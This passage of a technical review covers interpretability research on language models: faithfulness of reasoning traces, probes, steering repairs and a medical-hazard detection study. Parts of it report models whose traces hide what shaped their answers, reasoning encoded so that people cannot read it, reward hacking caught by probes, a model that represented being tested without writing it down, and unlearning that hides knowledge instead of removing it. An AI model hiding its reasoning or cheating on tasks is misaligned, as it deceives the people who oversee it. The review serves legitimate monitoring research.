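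This is good causal evidence that many traces help determine the answer, rather than just justifying one the model has already settled on. But it doesn't show that the traces accurately explain why the model chose its answer. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and the argument then leads the model to choose B. The trace caused the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the professor's opinion had shaped the argument. Some traces also state their conclusion before the final answer, and in those cases the indirect effect may come largely from the model copying that conclusion.

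Zaman and Srivastava's case for incompleteness is weaker. They drew 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that led to the suggested option, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n traces. This chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16 for the professor's opinion in Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% in the other two small models. It hardly rose for the metadata and the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions occurred at random, the chance should grow similarly for all the hints.

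But different base rates are enough to produce the difference. If 10% of traces mention a hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent traces mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If only 0.5% mention it, the chance is 8%. The result shows that a model *can* mention the hint, which doesn't help a user who sees one trace. The researchers' judge was also poor at spotting acknowledgements, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Their tests of whether traces mattered don't depend on the judge, since the results were the same when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

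*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares the two routes more directly, using arithmetic problems that come with a suggested answer. The researchers change the suggested number, for instance by doubling it or flipping its sign, either in the prompt or where the trace repeats it. They then measure in which place the change affects the answer more. Arithmetic suits this test because the hints were right in 75% of the training problems. A model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying them, so changing the numbers is the only way to tell where it got its answer.

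### Easy questions and hard ones

A model's answers depend heavily on its trace in some tasks but not in others. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found this in 2023 by cutting traces short, adding mistakes to them and paraphrasing them.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the process through whole traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's eventual choice among four options in three ways:

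- A *probe* combined the hidden states of all tokens so far. (Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.)
- *Forced answering* cut the trace off and made the model choose immediately.
- A *monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the answer it had settled on, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor did so only later. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the trace began and stayed there. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

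The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed along the trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller contrast between easy and hard questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, the probe started near chance even on the recall questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model can therefore need written work on a question that a large model can answer with almost none.

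Boppana and colleagues call the text that follows an early answer performative, which may be too strong. Before a trace begins, the monitor has nothing to read, so some gap is unavoidable whenever the model can answer at once. The model might also use the rest of the trace to check its answer. In one example, R1 switched from a confident answer about Python after noticing that the question specified Python 3. Still, the checking rarely mattered on easy questions. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident would have saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence would have saved half the tokens while keeping the same share of the accuracy, so even on hard questions, much of the text doesn't change the answer.

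Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking, which suggest a change of mind, were about half as common in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). But they didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, so a single such phrase is weak evidence that the prediction shifted at that point.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the step in a reasoning trace at which the model's answer becomes fixed. The researchers cut the trace after every step, had the model complete its answer, and found the point from which the final answer no longer changed. This takes up to n + 1 runs for a trace of n steps, so they trained probes to detect this point from hidden states. The probes worked in several model families.

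The best evidence that models need some of their traces comes from tasks they can't do in one run, such as Sinha and colleagues' long running totals, which even very large models couldn't manage without a trace. A model that depends on its trace has to write its intermediate results into the text in some form, even if it leaves out a hint that affected them. However, Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret. The answer can also be wrong when the trace is correct, because a model can misreport the result it has just written.

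### Two patterns in failed traces

The probabilities of a trace's tokens can also help predict whether a model's final answer will be wrong. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) calculated the entropy at each token and four similar measures, such as the difference between the two highest probabilities. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens, over longer stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace. A simple classifier predicted failure from the ten numbers for each length, and they compared its PR-AUC across lengths.

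They distinguish two patterns:

- *Committed failure*: prediction is best after an early part of the trace and gets worse as more tokens are added. Thoria and colleagues think that the model has settled on a wrong approach by then, so that later tokens only add noise.
- *Persistent uncertainty*: prediction keeps improving to the end, because signs of uncertainty accumulate throughout.

Of 23 pairings of a model with a problem set, 14 showed the first pattern and nine showed the second. Gemma 4 31B showed committed failure on programming problems, and Llama 3.1 8B showed persistent uncertainty on competition mathematics. The same model can show different patterns on different problem sets. GPT-OSS-20B showed persistent uncertainty on grade-school mathematics but committed failure on the harder competition problems.

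Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, including all 14 with committed failure. But they classified a combination as committed because an early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole, so the 14 successes follow from the definition. Choosing the best of several lengths for the early part also favours it over the whole. The early part's average advantage was only 0.013 in PR-AUC, and in most of the 14 combinations it was too small to rule out chance. The advantage was clearer in a few, including Gemma on programming problems.

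Even a real advantage wouldn't prove that the model had committed to an answer, because averaging over a long trace can dilute an informative beginning whether or not it had. Forced answering, in which researchers cut the trace short and make the model answer, would be a better test. If the model gave its final wrong answer at the supposed commitment point and at every later cut, the two methods would support each other.

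The distinction matters for self-consistency, a method that samples several traces and takes the most common answer. If a model makes the same mistake in every trace, its answers agree and the error goes unnoticed. Thoria and colleagues tested this on GPQA-Diamond with 15 traces per question from three models, one of which they had classified as committed. In all three, agreement between the answers predicted failure much better than token uncertainty did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.42, so the committed model can't have made the same mistake every time. Combining the two signals added 0.026 to 0.045, an improvement that could be due to chance within any one model.

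## Can an error be corrected at the stage where it arises?

A claim about where an error arises also predicts what should repair it. If a late layer overrides a correct count, removing that layer's contribution should restore the count. If a model ranks answers well but has a badly placed threshold, moving the threshold should be enough, as it largely was for the small model that answered YES to every logic problem. Similar predictions have held for back-patching on two-step questions and for reasoning traces on stored facts that a model couldn't recall directly.

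A repair supports a diagnosis only if it leaves most right answers unchanged. A change that fixes 20 answers and breaks 15 has a net gain of 5, but it may just be disturbing the model. Even a repair that breaks few right answers doesn't prove the diagnosis, because the editing method ROME could make a model output a new fact by changing almost any layer, whether or not causal tracing had found the old fact there.

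### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two models 400 messages like those a US public health insurance programme receives. The models had to say whether each message contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. Doctors had judged that 144 of the messages contained one, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. A program searched the models' free-text replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted any match as a detection.

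Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages. Yet a linear probe trained on its hidden states, averaged over each message's tokens, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.982 at layer 23. The researchers tried four ways of getting this information into the replies:

- *Concepts*: the other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. For each message, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard.
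- *Features*: they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features, on layer 14 of Qwen. They then set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in detected hazards, or to twice that level.
- *A direction at layer 22*: at this layer, the logit lens showed the clearest difference between detected and missed hazards in how highly words such as "ambulance" ranked. The researchers steered the model there.
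- *A direction at layer 23*: they also steered the model at the layer where the probe did best.

Each direction is the average hidden state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1. The researchers added it to the last token's hidden state with a strength α. The table shows how many misses each method fixed and how many correct detections it broke.

| Intervention | Misses fixed | Detections broken |
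|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
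| Qwen: random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best result raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 and left 60 misses uncorrected. This may overstate the improvement, because the researchers computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. But at strength 5, a random direction lost more detections than it gained, so the choice of direction seems to have mattered.

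These counts cover only the hazards. The direction points from missed hazards towards detected ones, so adding it might make the model more likely to flag any message. If the model detected 15 more hazards with steering but also flagged 50 more harmless messages, steering would have lowered its threshold for flagging without making it better at distinguishing hazards from harmless messages.

The Steerling results look much like what chance would produce without any steering. The model detected 47 of the 132 hazards in this part of the test, or 36%, and its baseline replies were randomly sampled. If every run flagged a random 36% of hazards, simply running the model again would "fix" about 30 misses and "break" about 30 detections. The study has no second unsteered run to measure this. Chance could also explain why the hazard concepts did best when the researchers set them to zero, even though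 raising them is what should help a model notice a hazard.

### When steering changes nothing

Editing the sparse autoencoder's features changed no outputs, even when the researchers edited random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits. Complete compensation is hard to believe, though, because a small perturbation in a random direction at layer 23 changed 14 verdicts. A fault in the code might have kept the edits from reaching the output, and comparing the logits with and without the edits would show whether it did.

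The features may also have been poor. The researchers trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 test messages. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, although the method is meant to describe each state with a few meaningful features.

They also chose the features by their association with hazards, which doesn't guarantee that the features influence the reply. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose individual MLP neurons both by what activates them and by what they contribute to the output. Those neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. The failure of 20 badly chosen features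 is therefore weak evidence that the information in a hidden state can't be used.

### Is the gap really 53 points?

Basu and colleagues subtract a detection rate of 45.1% from an AUC of 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its actions. But AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, while the detection rate is measured at one particular threshold. Even a perfect ranking would detect only 45% of hazards if the threshold were strict enough.

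The published counts allow a fairer comparison, since a yes-or-no verdict is a score with two values and so has an AUC. If ties count as half, that AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless messages correctly classified as harmless. For Qwen, it is (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or 0.65.

The origin of the messages is another problem. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages were real ones from patients' records. A classifier could therefore ignore the medical content, call every doctor-written message a hazard and still do quite well:

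| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's replies | 70% | 0.65 |
| Origin of the message only | 80% | 0.83 |
| Probe at layer 0 | 95.5% | 0.964 |
| Probe at layer 23 | 96.3% | 0.982 |

The probe was 26 percentage points more accurate than the replies, and a classifier that recognised only the doctor's style would have been 10 points more accurate than them. Style can't explain the whole gap, because classifying messages by whether the doctor wrote them gives 80 errors, and the probe made only 15. The probe must therefore have classified at least 185 of the 200 doctor-written messages correctly, so it also separated hazards from harmless messages by the same author.

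The probe could have classified the messages by their vocabulary. At layer 0, the averaged hidden state is little more than a blend of the words in the message, and the probe already classified 382 of 400 messages correctly, compared with 385 at layer 23. The lowest AUC was 0.954, at layer 3. These results suggest that the probe learned from the doctors' labels which words go with hazards, and they give little evidence that Qwen computed over its layers whether a message was dangerous. A classifier trained on word counts would show how much the hidden states add, but the study doesn't include one.

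The program that graded the replies was also too strict. According to the model's instructions, a care coordinator had shared the message, so a natural reply is to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The program looked for "call your doctor" and missed this wording. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and the gap, as the researchers calculate it, fell from 53 to 25 percentage points.

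Basu and colleagues say that the strict grading doesn't bias their estimates of the interventions' effects, because it applied equally with and without steering. That seems doubtful, because about 40 of the 79 misses count as detections under the better list, so roughly half of the errors they tried to repair weren't errors. The steering direction, which runs from "missed" to "detected" hazards, must then partly represent the difference between two ways of recommending a doctor. Some of the 19 fixes may be only changes of wording, and many of the 60 remaining misses may have needed no fix.

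The study shows that these methods, used in this way, did not produce good replies even though the probe worked well. It is much weaker evidence that Qwen had recognised the hazards and failed to act on them, because steering would also fail if the hidden states represented words that suggest a hazard but not a judgement that there was one.

### Writing a probe's answer back into the model

A more successful repair used the same Qwen model. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

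Suppose the knowledge probe gives options A to D the scores k = (1, 3, 0, 0), while the prediction probe gives them p = (4, 1, 0, 0). The model is about to choose A, though B looks right to the knowledge probe. The researchers make the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the other probe's scores:

h_new = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

Here W holds the weights of the prediction probe, with one column per option. After the edit, the prediction probe outputs (1, 3, 0, 0). Dai and Fan tried the same kind of edit, with a single direction, but failed to change a model's count at the final token. Park and colleagues could also strengthen the knowledge scores before writing them in, and they edited one, three or six layers.

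This edit depends on the question, unlike a fixed steering direction. It can move one answer from A to B and another from B to A, and it changes an answer little when the two probes agree. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after editing six layers, along with the accuracy of the knowledge probe.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Probe | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
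| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| BBH, algorithmic tasks | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| BBH, language tasks | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ (bias about age) | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| BBQ (bias about religion) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 |

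Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. On TruthfulQA, Llama gained nearly 17 points, compared with under 6 points from ordinary steering. The number of layers edited can matter a lot, since editing three layers instead of six would have raised Llama's score on bias about religion to 76.5%. These are net figures, so they don't show how many right answers the edit made wrong.

Park and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a misalignment between what a model encodes and what it predicts. They report that the knowledge and prediction probes use different directions, and that the angle between the two sets of directions is larger on tests with a larger gap. Across eight tests, the rank correlation between gap and angle was 0.976 for Llama and a less certain 0.619 for Qwen. But this correlation partly follows from how they trained the probes. The more often a model is wrong, the more the two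 probes' training labels differ, and the more their weights should differ too.

The success of the edit is good evidence that the prediction directions influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the right answer, because the knowledge probe was trained on the answer key, so the edit brings in information from outside the model. If researchers took the scores of a classifier that doesn't use the model's hidden states and wrote them into the same directions, the model's accuracy would presumably rise too. Comparing the two gains would show how much of the original gain comes from the model's own knowledge.

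The results across tests also suggest that the probe learned how some tests work. The right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13–27% of cases and the knowledge probe in 38–51%. A few hundred labelled questions could teach a probe to choose "undetermined" more often without revealing anything the model knew about a particular question. On four of the five tests that mostly measure knowledge, including those on school science and biomedical research, the probe was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the model, so there was almost nothing to repair. On the fifth, a humanities test, the probe was more accurate by 2.6 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. Probes trained on one test rarely helped much on another, although those trained on TruthfulQA increased agreement on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points.

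The source of the errors is clearest in school mathematics. Choosing among four options, Qwen was right 47.8% of the time. The edit raised this to 49.2%, and even the probe reached only 50.3%. But when Qwen saw the questions without options and could write freely, it was right 91.6% of the time. The hidden state before an immediate answer usually didn't contain a solution that a linear probe could find, so the model needed more computation, which realignment couldn't replace. In free writing, the edit raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% but lowered it in mathematics to 90.7%.

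### Detecting an error without correcting it

In 10 of the 12 cases above, the knowledge probe was more accurate than the repaired model. Someone who only wanted right answers to those tests could therefore output the probe's choice and leave the hidden states unchanged. Basu and colleagues similarly suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person.

Monitoring is easier than repair because it tolerates more mistakes. Among the real messages in the study, 6% contained a hazard. At that rate, 60 of every 1,000 messages would be hazardous. A monitor that catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages would flag 57 of those 60, along with 47 of the 940 harmless ones. A nurse could check all 104 flagged messages and dismiss the false alarms. If the same monitor triggered automatic steering, the steering could damage the replies to the 47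 harmless messages and might still not fix the replies to the 57 hazardous ones.

A monitor can also detect an error without identifying its cause. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes pick up an internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and they need little enough compute to run while the model works. Such a signal could be useful for detection even if it is only a by-product of the cheating, but removing it might then stop the detection without stopping the cheating.

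The same components can also work better for one purpose, steering or detection, than for the other. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they studied matched trained methods at steering but usually did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Some newer tools describe a hidden state in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns a hidden state h into a short text, the other turns the text back into a hidden state ĥ, and reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h:

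h → text → ĥ

The training rewards the texts only for allowing the reconstruction, not for being true or readable. They still read like plausible descriptions, and they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model represented that someone was testing it but didn't write this down. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods. These checks are necessary because the language model that produces the texts can make up plausible claims.

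This kind of work has become more central at Anthropic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to mainly seek a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now favours work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

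Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team also uses interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved. This can lead to a repair, but that may mean changing the training rather than adjusting hidden states while the model runs.

### Repairs that change the weights

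Basu and colleagues suggest that further training might succeed where steering fails, because it can change how a model produces its replies instead of intervening on one layer. However, training can stop a model from making an error on the test without removing the cause.

"Unlearning" shows this in reverse. It aims to make a model lose knowledge, such as facts useful for cyberattacks, so the change has to be made at the storage stage. Developers train the model on texts it should forget and then check that its accuracy on questions about them has dropped. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The models had mechanisms resembling a backdoor (a learned response to particular inputs) that lowered their test accuracy while the facts remained in the weights.

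Those facts were still encoded, and the training had blocked their recall. A user who asks the test questions sees the same wrong answers whether the facts were erased or blocked. The difference matters to a developer who wants the knowledge gone, because a differently worded prompt or further training might make blocked facts available again.
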